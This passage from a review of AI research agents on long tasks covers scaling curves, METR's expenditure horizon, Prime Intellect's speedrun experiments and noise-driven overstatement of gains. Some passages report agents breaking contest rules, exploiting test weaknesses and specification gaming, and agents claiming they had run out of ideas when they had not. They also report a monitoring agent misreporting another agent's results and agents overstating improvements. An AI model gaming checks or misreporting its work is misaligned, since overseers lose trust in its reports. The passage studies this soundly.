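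S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half that ceiling, and β sets how sharply it rises. An invented agent with t_mid = 2 hours and β = 0.5 would reach half its ceiling after 2 hours, two thirds after 8 and four fifths after 32, so each fourfold increase in time adds less than the one before.

The fit explains 99.8% of the variation in the average curves, but a high figure is easier to reach here because a best score can only rise and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the jumps. All four S-shaped curves that the researchers tried fit about equally well, with typical errors of 0.39 to 0.40 points. A straight line in the logarithm of time did clearly worse, at 0.72. The formula also did well at forecasting, which is a harder test. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12 hours to within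 a point. The same shape also fitted runs of 28 hours on 80 tasks and of 72 hours on 18 tasks.

The formula describes averages over many tasks and can't predict a single run. In one 12-hour attempt to reconstruct a gravitational-wave signal, an agent raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0 in uneven jumps, the largest between the fourth and fifth hours. The speedrun is also a single task, so a forecast based on its first day could miss a similar jump.

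*EdgeBench* also reports that agents' learning speed, defined as the points gained in two hours, doubled about every three months between September 2025 and April 2026. To reduce the effect of what each model already knew, the researchers chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same. This is evidence of faster early progress, but a two-hour measure doesn't count improvement on later days. EdgeBench doesn't establish whether people would still overtake the agents. It reports an average of 57 hours of expert effort per task, but finding when people overtake the agents would require experts' scores at several points in time.

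### What long tasks add to short ones

Agents may fail more often on long tasks simply because long tasks offer more chances to fail. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that completes a single repair 80% of the time. If the outcomes are independent, it will complete four in a row 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time, even though the fourth repair is no harder for it than the first. A success rate of 41% on the long task could therefore have been predicted from the short tests, but a rate of 10% would mean that something about the long task had made the repairs harder.

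To measure the difference, they propose dividing a long task into stages that a program can check. The evaluator starts the agent at each stage with the earlier ones correctly completed and estimates its chance of success, qᵢ. Multiplying these chances gives the expected success rate for the whole task, which the evaluator compares with the observed rate in complete runs:

horizon residual = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

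In the example, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.4, which means the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as the short tests predict. A residual of zero means the short tests account for the result, and a negative residual means the agent does better in the long-horizon run than they predict.

Existing studies suggest that the residual can be large. In ChainSWE, agents worked through a series of bugs in the same software. They solved 58.9% when the earlier bugs had correct fixes, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. SWE-Milestone found a wider gap, with scores of about 80% or more on separate milestones and at most 38% in continuous work. That gap is harder to interpret, because multiplying 80% across only four milestones already gives 41%. Peng and colleagues point out that nobody has yet made the proper prediction by multiplying the separate scores along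 the chain.

Their paper proposes the procedure without testing it experimentally, and none of the studies they reviewed follows all of it. The procedure also requires many runs. With 20 attempts at each of the four repairs and 20 at the whole task, their approximate formula gives a standard error of about 0.7 on the residual of 1.4. Raising the number of attempts at the whole task to 100 reduces the error to just under 0.4. Dividing the task into stages adds further uncertainty, because giving the agent a list of stages may reveal part of the solution. A residual could result from a confusing history, damaged code or poor planning. To find out which, the evaluator has to change one of these at a time, for example by clearing the agent's history but keeping its code.

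Research runs rarely have stages that an agent passes or fails, but they allow a similar comparison. *EdgeBench* gave Opus 4.8 one continuous 12-hour run on each of 17 tasks and compared it with the best of six separate 2-hour attempts that each started from scratch. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points, and the best separate attempts averaged 36.1. A longer history helped the agent here but hurt agents in ChainSWE. This is likely because an agent improving a score can return to its best version after a mistake, while the agents in ChainSWE had to keep building on their mistakes.

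### The expenditure horizon

METR proposed the expenditure horizon to compare agents with people across a range of budgets. It is the budget at which an agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement on a given problem. The agent achieves more at smaller budgets, and people achieve more at larger ones.

Suppose an agent improves a program by 0.8% with its first $400, reaches 1.2% after spending $1,500, and finds nothing more. Suppose also that human researchers improve the same program by 1% for every $2,500 they spend.

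| Money spent | Agent's gain | Human gain |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| $1,500 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| $5,000 | 1.2% | 2.0% |

The expenditure horizon is $3,000, because people need $2,500 for each 1% gain and the agent gained 1.2%. Once an agent has stalled, its horizon depends only on the size of its gain and how much people need to spend to gain 1%. If the agent had needed $2,500 instead of $1,500 to reach 1.2%, the horizon would still be $3,000.

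The horizon differs from both the amount a laboratory should spend on the agent and the amount it would save. In the example, the agent's first $400 replaces $2,000 of human work, saving $1,600. The next $1,100 buys another 0.4%, which people could provide for $1,000. The laboratory would therefore do best to stop the agent at $400 and hand the work over to people. METR calls the saving a better measure of economic value, but prefers the horizon because it is easier to explain and estimate.

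To set the human baseline for the speedrun, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. They had spent 142 hours on improvements totalling 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion, which gave 10 hours for each 1%. The model's estimates for the six records were too low by a factor of 1.58, and correcting for this gives about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, each 1% costs $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

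Individual records vary widely around this average. One took 5 hours of work for a 1.3% gain, and another took 16 hours for 0.3%. METR uses a straight line because the average stayed surprisingly stable as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, but it doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

METR then ran six models from record 78, which takes 85.56 seconds to train. Each model could spend up to $10,000 over five days on the language model and GPUs combined. Two, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, had a horizon of $0 because their apparent gains disappeared when METR measured them again. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, with a gain of about 1.5%, while GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and a gain of about 1%. For comparison, METR estimates that people put about $250,000 of labour into the speedrun between May 2024 and April 2026.

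The speedrun's maintainer would accept only the changes that account for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Counting only those changes would reduce the models' horizons to about $2,000 and $1,150, respectively. The maintainer rejected some changes that were fitted too closely to the exact target loss of 3.28, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached that loss.

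### How far to trust the human line

The cost of human work is the least reliable number in this calculation. METR did not count about 500 hours that one contributor spent thinking and talking about the speedrun. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds about 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours from the interviews. METR also left out the time other researchers spent on the papers behind some of the records. Leaving out GPU costs matters much less, since the same contributor spent only about $3,000 on computing for all 18 records.

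METR recalculated the horizons of its two strongest models under different assumptions:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

From the first row to the second, the assumed cost of human work rises 2.5-fold and Opus 4.8's horizon rises 27-fold. When human work is cheap, people overtake the agent before it has found its main improvements, but at the higher cost they overtake it only after it has stalled. The order of the two models also changes in the first row, although they differ there by only $40. The $14,400 figure is beyond the $10,000 budget, so it relies on the assumption that Opus 4.8 would have found little more with extra money. The measured speed-up of 1.5% depends on none of these assumptions, and a report should give it alongside the horizon.

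Other measures based on human effort have the same weakness. METR's better-known time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Their doubling rate across models changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Comparing models against the same human estimate is therefore safer than relying on the absolute figure, provided the error is similar for all tasks.

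METR's criteria for choosing a problem already cover several limits of the method. Another limit is that a horizon exists only if agents run out of improvements sooner than people do. If an agent kept pace with people at every budget, it would have no horizon, and METR would compare the cost of each further 1% improvement directly.

The largest omission is people working with AI. People who use agents well should do better than either would alone, and the agents' horizon doesn't measure that benefit. METR warns that the benefit isn't guaranteed, citing a 2025 experiment in which people did worse with AI than without it. A controlled comparison of researchers working with and without agents would show whether they benefit, but it is difficult to organise.

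The figures also go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Fable 5, Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. On Prime Intellect's optimizer task, Fable 5 cut the number of steps about twice as much as Opus 4.8 did. This suggests that the newer model has a longer horizon, but the task and starting point differ from METR's, so the result does not give a dollar figure.

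### The share of human progress recovered

*NanoGPT-Bench*, from the AI company Intology, also compares agents with the history of the speedrun, by measuring how much of the human progress the agents can reproduce. Codex, Claude Code and autoresearch recovered 9.3% of that progress. They used most of their computation on hyperparameter tuning and rarely tried new algorithms.

The recovered share measures how much of the progress people have already made was matched by agents, whatever either of them spent, while METR's expenditure horizon measures how much money an agent can usefully compete for, even if nobody knows how much progress remains. In the invented example above, if people later improved the same program by 12%, the agent's 1.2% would be a tenth of their progress. If they improved it by 40% instead, the agent's share would be only 3%, but its horizon would still be $3,000. If human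 labour cost half as much, the horizon would fall to $1,500 and the share would not change.

The two measures also need different starting points. A recovered share requires an older version that people have since improved substantially, which increases the risk that the agent has already read their solutions. An expenditure horizon can start from the latest record, because it needs only an estimate of how much people would have to spend on the next 1% improvement.

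The share of human progress that an agent recovers also depends on which part of that progress the evaluator chooses. Prime Intellect uses the same kind of measure for its optimizer task, where Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap between the baseline and a human record that had by then fallen to 2,600 steps. That whole gap is a 21% reduction in steps, on a track far narrower than the main speedrun, so the result does not mean that Fable 5 is nine times as good at research as the agents in NanoGPT-Bench.

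## What agents do over days of unattended work

A final score doesn't show whether a weak result came from poor ideas, careless experiments or hours in which nothing ran. The fullest evidence on how agents spend their time comes from two experiments that Prime Intellect ran in 2026 on the optimizer track of the nanoGPT speedrun, where fewer training steps are better. The company published the agents' notes and logs from both.

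### May 2026: two agents with internet access

Prime Intellect used two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 (both April 2026 models). Over two weeks, the agents ran about 10,000 experiments on spare computers and used about 14,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200s, an average of 1.4 GPU-hours per experiment.

According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, the public archive of this work, the reference version of the Muon optimizer needed 3,500 steps, and the best public record was 3,225 when the agents started. The table gives each agent's best step count.

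| Session | Conditions | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The agents search separately | 3,296 | 3,100 |
| First, continued | Each agent receives the other's best directions | 3,205 | – |
| Novelty | Every idea has to be new | no gain | no gain |
| Second | Both agents start with all the earlier results | 3,037 | 3,040 |
| Third | Both agents continue overnight | 2,950 | 2,930 |

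People were improving the record at the same time and had passed both agents before the third session, but the agents finished ahead of the human best of 2,990.

Prime Intellect's staff intervened in the runs about 100 times, or seven times a day. Most of these interventions were only checks on what an agent was doing, which a monitoring agent later took over. Staff also stepped in when an agent broke the contest's rules, spent too long on one method or needed a restart. One early correction mattered a great deal because the agents did not follow their written instructions to keep improving after every record until a person made clear that beating 3,500 steps was not enough.

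### Old ideas in new combinations

In the novelty session, each idea had to differ from the public leaderboard, published papers and the agents' earlier work. Neither agent found one that improved the baseline. In the other sessions, they made progress by combining and tuning published methods.

The failed session is weaker evidence against the agents' ideas than it seems, because the agents often tested new optimizers badly. They tuned settings specific to the new method without first retuning basic ones such as the learning rate. Prime Intellect suspects they therefore abandoned some good directions too early, citing the optimizer SOAP in the first session. By the third session, both agents' best recipes used SOAP for part of the model.

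Access to other people's work helped one agent try a related idea sooner. Muon takes a layer's update matrix and makes its strength roughly equal in every direction. Two variants also even out the rows of the matrix, NorMuon after this step and MuonEq before it. Although the two are nearly the same idea, Codex first tried MuonEq about 74 hours after NorMuon. Claude Code took less time because it started a subagent (a second copy of the model that works on a side task), which found MuonEq among the public submissions.

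Claude Code added a third variant, Contra-Muon, to its recipe only because the agent had stopped working and someone restarted it. The new session downloaded the latest submissions and found the method there. Neither agent reliably looked for new submissions during a run, so Prime Intellect recommends building a regular check into the loop. The final result of 2,930 steps therefore measures both how well the agents experimented and how well they used new human research.

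### August 2026: 18 models without the internet

For its second experiment, Prime Intellect cut off that stream. It started 153 runs with 18 models, using eight H200s for each run. Each agent received a rulebook, the training script with its 3,290-step baseline, and one message with instructions to keep beating the current best and never ask for input. The scaffold repeated the message if the agent got stuck. The agent could see only its own files, the dataset and the installed software, and its only outside connection was to the model itself. It knew a better method existed but not what it was.

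Most of the leading models were only weeks or months old. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna in late June 2026 (Latent.Space, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol / Terra / Luna*, 2026). In early July, Clark (*Import AI 464*, 2026) counted Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 among the recent frontier models. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were available by August. The results do not cover any model released since September.

The human record was 2,600 steps, from a submission that the contest had not yet accepted. Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps in 8.7 days, closing 81.7% of the gap between the baseline and that record. Opus 5 got down to 2,920 steps in 2.9 days, closing 53.6%. Of the 19 combinations of model and scaffold that produced a valid result, ten closed less than a quarter of the gap.

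These runs are better than typical ones because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model, compared them after about 24 hours and continued only the most promising. Two runs of the same model could be about 54 steps apart at that point, so small differences in the ranking are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

GPT-5.5 took part in both experiments, reaching 2,950 steps in May but only 3,234 in a 1.1-day run in August. The August run had far less time and computation, no earlier results to build on and no internet, so the 284-step difference does not show how much any one of these mattered. However, Codex had also reached only 3,296 in May while searching separately and reading few public submissions. Both results suggest that much of Codex's later progress in May depended on material it inherited or read.

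Fable 5 went further than either May agent without reading any submissions during the run. It used eight GPUs for 8.7 days, or about 1,670 GPU-hours, roughly an eighth of the May total. The newer model evidently needed much less help from current human work, although it may have learned relevant methods in training.

Even so, none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Fable's changes of image size in the image-classifier contest were also a known idea, though a valuable one to bring to that contest. According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, four of Fable's five runs started on small images and enlarged them later. This is standard in speed contests on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, but nobody had used it in the public records of the smaller contest.

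### What the strong runs did differently

Fable 5 and Opus 5 led whether Prime Intellect gave every model the same time, number of experiments or number of output tokens, so the amount of work doesn't explain the ranking. In Prime Intellect's table of best runs, GPT-5.6 Sol ran 963 experiments and Opus 5 ran only 292, but Opus 5's recipe needed 122 fewer steps.

The models had similar ideas, and almost all of them found the same winning ones. They differed in how they tested ideas and what they did with the results.

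When a change gave a borderline result, stronger agents repeated it on three seeds and ran the full eight-seed test only if they judged it likely to pass. Weaker agents rejected a whole family of methods after one seed, and discarded gains that were too small to set a record alone but could have added up. Strong agents also questioned the rulebook's noise estimate, which was slightly too high. Agents measured the noise themselves in 62 of about 100 runs, and those runs were concentrated near the top of the results.

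The agents also returned to ideas that had failed. A change that does nothing in one recipe may help in another, because the parts interact. After other parts of its recipe had changed, Opus 5 went back to tuning β2, which controls how much weight the optimizer gives to the size of earlier gradients, and this led to a new record. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that each made the result worse alone but improved it together. One late return to an earlier idea saved 31 steps.

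Strong agents also removed parts that no longer helped. After adding a new component, they removed the existing ones one at a time and retrained. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms responsible for its previous record because a new normalization step had made them useless. The agents in May rarely did this unprompted, and pruning accounted for only about 5% of their experiments. One thorough round of pruning, in which Claude Code also retuned some settings, improved its final recipe by about 20 steps, a third of its 60-step lead over the human record.

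Prime Intellect identified these habits by reading logs of runs whose scores it already knew. The habits plausibly explain the ranking, but the company did not test any of them, for example by requiring weak agents to repeat borderline results.

### How one agent repaired a failed idea

Kimi K3's work on the SOAP optimizer, in a run with Claude Code, shows how an agent can tell a bad idea from a bad implementation. SOAP finds the main directions in which a layer's gradients vary, rotates each gradient into those directions and then scales each direction separately. In the agent's first test, training with SOAP ended at a loss of 4.788, compared with about 3.31 for Muon, and a bug can easily cause a gap that large.

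Instead of immediately launching another full training job, the agent wrote a small problem with a known answer, in which an optimizer has to recover a hidden matrix from noisy gradients. After 400 steps, ordinary gradient descent had an error of 0.0076, while SOAP still had an error of 0.7886. The fault therefore also appeared in the small problem, where the agent could examine it with less compute.

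It then measured the cosine of the angle between SOAP's update and the gradient, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. At step 50 the cosine was 0.015, so the update was almost at right angles to the gradient.

SOAP recalculates its directions at regular intervals and then has to convert its stored averages to the new directions. The agent's code correctly rotated the average gradient, but it also applied the same rotation to the average *squared* gradient, which is wrong because squared values don't rotate in the same way. The agent kept the rotation for the average gradient and rebuilt the squared average from scratch each time. The cosine at step 50 rose to 0.466.

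Back in full training, the repaired version reached 3.571, much better than 4.788 but still far behind Muon's 3.309. The agent rejected SOAP, but it had now at least tested a working version. The result applies only to SOAP as this agent set it up, since the May recipes had used SOAP successfully for part of the model.

### How long runs fail

Most failures leave a recognisable trace, and an evaluator can look for it while the run is still going.

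| Failure | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|
| Stopping early | The agent announces that it has no ideas left or asks for direction, and no new job starts |
| Endless hyperparameter sweeps | Many experiments in a row change the same few settings, and the best score stays put |
| Ending experiments too soon | Loss curves break off before the learning rate has come down |
| Rejecting an idea because of a bug | A crash or an absurdly high loss precedes a note that the idea failed, with no corrected test |
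| Losing track after context compression | The agent repeats finished work or relies on results that its own log contradicts |
| Waiting for a dead job | The process still exists, but the log's size and last training step do not change |
| Reasoning instead of testing | The run contains only a handful of actions, with long gaps between them |

Early stopping was the largest problem for Claude Code in May. In its first session, it was idle for about 22 hours because it had stopped by itself. About 43 hours into the session, it wrote "SESSION FINAL" and ended its loop, then resumed a minute or so later. Over the next few hours, it declared its options exhausted and resumed several more times. At 47 hours it stopped again, and did not resume until a person told it to continue two and a half hours later. Its instructions were to start a research subagent in this situation. The later discovery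 of Contra-Muon shows that the agent's claim to have run out of options was unreliable.

Codex, by contrast, was almost never idle, but it could spend hours on the same hyperparameters. GPU use alone would have made this look like productive work, so an evaluator should also track the time since the last improvement and how much successive experiments differ. Codex also cut some experiments short. The loss often drops quickly as the learning rate falls towards the end of training, so a recipe that is behind halfway through may still finish ahead.

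The clearest case of an agent dropping a good idea because of a bug comes from Grok 4.5 in August. It tried row normalization, the principle behind NorMuon, and dropped it twice because of errors in its own scaling code. In other weak runs, agents treated a crash as proof that the idea was bad. An evaluator can catch this by checking whether every rejected method had at least one run that trained normally.

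Context compression is a risk in any run that lasts for days, because the agent continues from a summary of its earlier work. In *ResearchGym*, agents made more wrong tool calls and false statements as their sessions grew, and the summaries tended to lose important details. Prime Intellect addressed this with a durable log. Codex constantly read and wrote notes and kept working after each compression, but the company believes this habit also reinforced its narrow search, because it kept returning to the same recipe in its notes.

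Subagents can cause similar confusion. In August, one agent found that its code had changed unexpectedly and suspected that a subagent had edited the shared folder. It later told its subagents to analyse results without editing files or launching jobs.

Another agent's summary can't be relied on to detect these failures. In May, a monitoring agent that used Claude reported Codex's best result as 3,027 steps, although the logs contained a valid result of 2,949. The agent explained that Codex had not committed the better run to the shared record, but the same report included uncommitted runs by Opus. Claude also stated that Codex had never repeated its experiments with different seeds, having missed the repeats because Codex named the files differently.

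### Research problems from published papers

The speedrun is one narrow task with a quick, reliable score. *ResearchGym*, from February 2026, uses five machine-learning problems taken from papers that leading conferences highlighted in 2025. The organisers removed each paper's method from its code and left the older baselines. The agent had 12 hours and $10 of model use to invent a method that beat those baselines. It could search the web, but the organisers blocked pages about the original papers.

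An agent based on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, made three attempts at each problem and beat the strongest baseline in 1 of the 15 runs. The task in that run was to explain which parts of a time series drive a model's prediction. The agent scored 0.589 on one version of the metric, ahead of the baseline (0.448) and the published method (0.463), but 0.525 on the other version, behind both (0.573 and 0.602). Averaged over the two versions, its score still beat the published method's.

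The organisers ran the agent again with a short description of the published method, to find out whether ideas or execution had held it back. On a problem in which a model has to learn new categories without forgetting old ones, the agent implemented the idea faithfully but reached 78.5% accuracy, below the baseline's 86.8%. On a reinforcement-learning problem, it understood the hint, but its data generator never produced any data, and the final score was about 2% of the published one. Having the right idea was not enough on either problem, which agrees with Prime Intellect's finding that models differ mainly in how they carry out and interpret experiments.

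The agents also misjudged whether their jobs were making progress, sometimes waiting on a stalled job and sometimes cancelling working ones. Claude Code with Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, was monitoring a training job whose log had stopped at 12:57. It checked the log six times between 20:46 and 22:13 and found the same size and time stamp each time. It noted that the time stamp was stuck but decided that the output was probably buffered. In another run, an agent cancelled three parallel jobs after 52 minutes because their logs were empty. A scaffold can prevent both errors by reporting the last completed training step instead of whether a process exists.

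Giving the best run on each problem another 12 hours and $10 did not improve the results. Prime Intellect's strongest models kept improving for days, so this limit does not apply to all agents. But the studies differ in model age, budget and kind of problem, and nobody has yet separated the effects of these differences. The 1-in-15 figure describes GPT-5 in one scaffold and is a poor guide to the models of summer 2026.

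### Persistence on a wider set of tasks

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 17 models, three times each, on the 36 research-engineering tasks in *AutoLab*, the same set Zheng and colleagues used to measure early stopping. The tasks include training models, speeding up software and solving algorithmic puzzles. On a scale from 0 to 1, Opus 4.6 (February 2026) averaged 0.68. Gemini 3.1 Pro (also February 2026) came second with 0.50, and GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 (both from the first half of 2026) scored 0.36 and 0.35.

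For tasks about speed, the score is

½ × ln(baseline time / agent's time) / ln(baseline time / reference time)

with limits at 0 and 1. Matching the human-written reference solution therefore earns 0.5. One task was to speed up attention, a central operation in language models, on a single processor core. The baseline took about 750 milliseconds and the reference 100. Opus 4.6 worked through 44 rounds of editing and measuring in about 40 minutes and reached 18 milliseconds, which corresponds to a score of about 0.93. Several strong models stalled at 50 to 80 milliseconds, while Grok 4.20 ran the test script once and stopped.

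Xu and colleagues conclude that an agent's persistence in measuring and revising its work predicts success better than the quality of its first attempt. Average scores rose with the number of steps and hours worked, but this correlation may partly arise because agents that keep finding improvements have more reason to continue. A different scaffold with instructions not to submit early helped two weaker models considerably but slightly lowered GPT-5.4's score.

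Working for a long time did not guarantee success either. Among the 11 main models, 302 of 1,188 runs scored zero, and the researchers read all of them. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 often submitted after very little work, while other models used up their budget without submitting anything. In 9 of its 12 attempts at GPU programming tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, spent so long reasoning before each action that it took fewer than ten actions before time ran out.

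### What happens between the first attempt and the last

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on the same 36 tasks in June and July 2026, for 756 runs in total. They asked every agent to save its work after each round and then scored the saved versions, which lets them compare persistence with the strength of the first attempt.

| Model | Released (2026) | Scored versions per run | First version's share of the run's best score | Average best score within a run |
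|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | April | 11.6 | 53% | 0.757 |
| GLM-5.2 | June | 16.0 | 46% | 0.687 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 10.1 | 45% | 0.680 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | 2.5 | 84% | 0.667 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | 4.9 | 64% | 0.623 |
| LongCat 2.0 | June | 5.4 | 58% | 0.575 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | June | 5.2 | 53% | 0.573 |

The three highest-scoring models all made at least ten versions per run, which supports the case for persistence. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to GPT-5.5 with only two or three versions because its first was so strong. An agent can therefore score well on tasks of 2 to 12 hours either by persisting or by producing a good first solution. A good first solution would help less on the speedrun, where the agent starts from a recipe that people have already tuned.

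Agents can end a run with a worse version than the best one they produced. DeepSeek V4 Pro's final versions retained 80% of its best score during the run, while the other models retained between 93% and 99%. Saving the best version automatically would remove this loss.

Li and colleagues also scored three parts of the process using fixed rules. Execution, which measures whether the agent's changes produced working code, varied little between models, from 0.880 to 0.967. Solution framing, which measures how early and how far the score rose, ranged from 0.473 to 0.612. Feedback control, which measures whether the agent kept its gains and recovered from setbacks, ranged from 0.772 to 0.928. These results are compatible with Prime Intellect's view that models have similar ideas and differ in how they run experiments. The execution score covers only whether code works, and solution framing is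 calculated from results, so it reflects careful testing as well as good ideas. In both studies, the ability to write code that runs no longer separates the models.

The same researchers measured what an agent loses when it forgets its earlier work. Near the middle of a run, they copied the agent, keeping its current solution but removing its history, notes and code comments. They then compared the next version that the copy and the original each produced. Across 32 tasks, having the history raised the average score for six of the seven models, by between 0.036 for Opus 4.7 and 0.145 for LongCat 2.0. Kimi K2.7 Code's average fell by 0.013, mainly because a few unfinished versions scored zero. In some cases the history did harm because the agent carried over a wrong conclusion or kept pursuing an approach that didn't work. A durable log should therefore record the conditions under which an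 idea failed, so that the agent can tell when to try it again.

New methods were also rare outside the speedrun. Li and colleagues had Opus 4.8 classify 252 solutions, the best of three for each model and task. The largest group, 111 solutions, combined several established techniques. People reviewed every solution that Opus 4.8 marked as new and counted only three as new approaches, all of which used familiar components in an unexpected way. They didn't review the other solutions for novelty, so they may have missed some. Another 16 solutions exploited a weakness in the test. The tasks also reward only the score, and combining known techniques is often the quickest way to improve it.

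## How noise and selection overstate a run's gains

The final score of an unattended run is usually the best of many noisy measurements, so part of it is luck. In a small example from Karpathy's early session, the agent kept seed 137. This overstatement grows when an evaluator reports only the best of several runs, and again when a team publishes only its best project. Its size depends on how much results vary when repeated and how many results someone chose from.

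### Where the noise comes from

Within one experiment, most of the noise comes from the random seed. A little comes from the GPUs, which may add the same numbers in a different order each time and so round the result differently. Prime Intellect deliberately left GPU noise out of its rulebook for the August runs, but the agents discovered it in 42 of about 100 runs.

What the agent tries during a run is also partly random. A language model picks each word by chance from the likely ones, so two runs from the same starting point soon try different ideas. Measuring this variation is expensive because it requires repeating the whole run.

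| Source of noise | How to measure it | Comparison it affects most |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Train the same code with several seeds | Two training recipes |
| GPU calculations | Train the same code several times with one seed | Two recipes trained on the same seed |
| The agent's path | Start the whole run again from the same point | Two models or two scaffolds |

In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), agents speed up existing programs. To separate measurement noise from differences in the agents' search, the organisers judged the finished programs from three runs each by GPT-6 Astra and Hy4-Preview twice more. Judging noise accounted for about a third of the variance between runs, and the agents' search for the rest. Three runs are too few for a precise split, and the 95% interval for the ratio of the two extends from 0.07 to 3.30. Still, scores from separate runs had a standard deviation of 2.5 to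 4.4 points, so a gap of a few points between two single runs does not show which agent is better.

Task order can also affect results. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) re-examined agents that keep a written memory of earlier tasks and are supposed to improve as it grows. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, performance fell by 4.5% instead of rising by the expected 1.5%.

Run times also vary between machines, so the nanoGPT speedrun measures a contributor's improvement against their own run of the existing code, then subtracts it from the official record. In an example from METR, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but a contributor who ran the same code measured 86.74. The contributor's changes cut that to 86.22, an improvement of 0.52 seconds, which gave an adjusted time of 85.58. Comparing 86.22 directly with the official 86.10 would have made the improved code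 look slower.

A noise figure from one set-up is not a safe guide to the noise in another. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) measured several training recipes in a port of autoresearch, and their standard deviations ranged from 0.011 to 0.112 bits per byte. The pooled standard deviation, 0.038, is larger than the total improvement of 0.028 in Karpathy's overnight run. Karpathy used different hardware, so his gain was not necessarily noise, but the same gain on the port's hardware would have been impossible to recognise from one run.

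### The best of many useless changes

Suppose an agent tries N changes that have no effect at all and measures each one once. Every score is the true value plus a random error with standard deviation σ. The change with the best score is the one with the luckiest error, so its apparent gain is, on average,

bias = σ × κ(N)

where κ(N) is the expected largest value among N independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

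| Useless changes tried (N) | Apparent gain of the best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 700 | 3.14 |

Karpathy's agent tried about 700 changes in two days. If all of them had been useless, the best-scoring one would still have looked better than it was by about 3.1 standard deviations of the measurement noise. This bias grows slowly with the number of changes tried, so halving the noise reduces it far more than halving the number of changes.

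In practice some changes do have an effect. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. Let s be the standard deviation of the changes' true effects and e that of the noise in each candidate's score. The best-scoring change beats the average change by κ(N) × √(s² + e²), and the real share of that lead is

s² / (s² + e²)

If the true effects vary as much as the noise, half of the lead is real, but if the noise is three times as large, only a tenth of the lead is real. This overestimate is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the value most.

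Hu and Tang tested the formula on models that rewrote their own instructions. Each round produced four rewrites, and the one that scored best on a small set of questions became the candidate for adoption. With 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured lead over the other rewrites was real. The average rewrite also made performance worse. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instructions, so the winner could appear to be an improvement even when all four rewrites were worse.

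Researchers can test any acceptance rule on a deliberately useless change. *Who Moved the Frontier?* used a change that only renamed a variable in the training code. A rule that compared one run with the change to one baseline run accepted it 8 times in 20, close to the 50% expected from chance. Averaging three runs on each side and requiring a gain of at least one standard error would reduce the chance of accepting the change to 16%.

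Selection also favours noisy recipes. Under the payment rule the paper proposes for research contests, a change with a true gain of 0.02 bits per byte earns 42% more on average if its own results are twice as noisy. A loop that keeps high-scoring changes can drift towards noisy recipes for the same reason, even if the agent isn't trying to exploit the noise.

### How luck produces a steady improvement curve

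A loop that keeps only improvements can produce a convincing curve without making any progress. If no change has an effect, the first has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the baseline's score, the second has a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. The expected number of apparent improvements in 700 attempts is therefore

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1

Improvements produced by chance would come quickly at first and then less often, as real ones do when the easy gains run out. In the session whose chart Karpathy published, the agent kept 15 of 83 changes. Chance alone would have produced about four, so luck does not explain the whole curve, but the chart cannot show which of the 15 were real improvements.

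*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' written verdicts with the logged results of 310 experiments on the nanoGPT speedrun. When an agent judged a result to be an improvement, the experiment had beaten the best so far only 16% of the time. The verdicts still carried some information, since the figure was 1% when the agent saw no improvement. On a set of chip-design tasks, 29% of claimed improvements were real, no better than the 31% for experiments on which the agent gave no verdict.

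False improvements also affect later work. On the speedrun, 194 of 324 follow-up experiments (60%) built on a gain that was not real. Shi and colleagues explain that the loss varies more between repeated runs of the same configuration than it does with most changes to that configuration.

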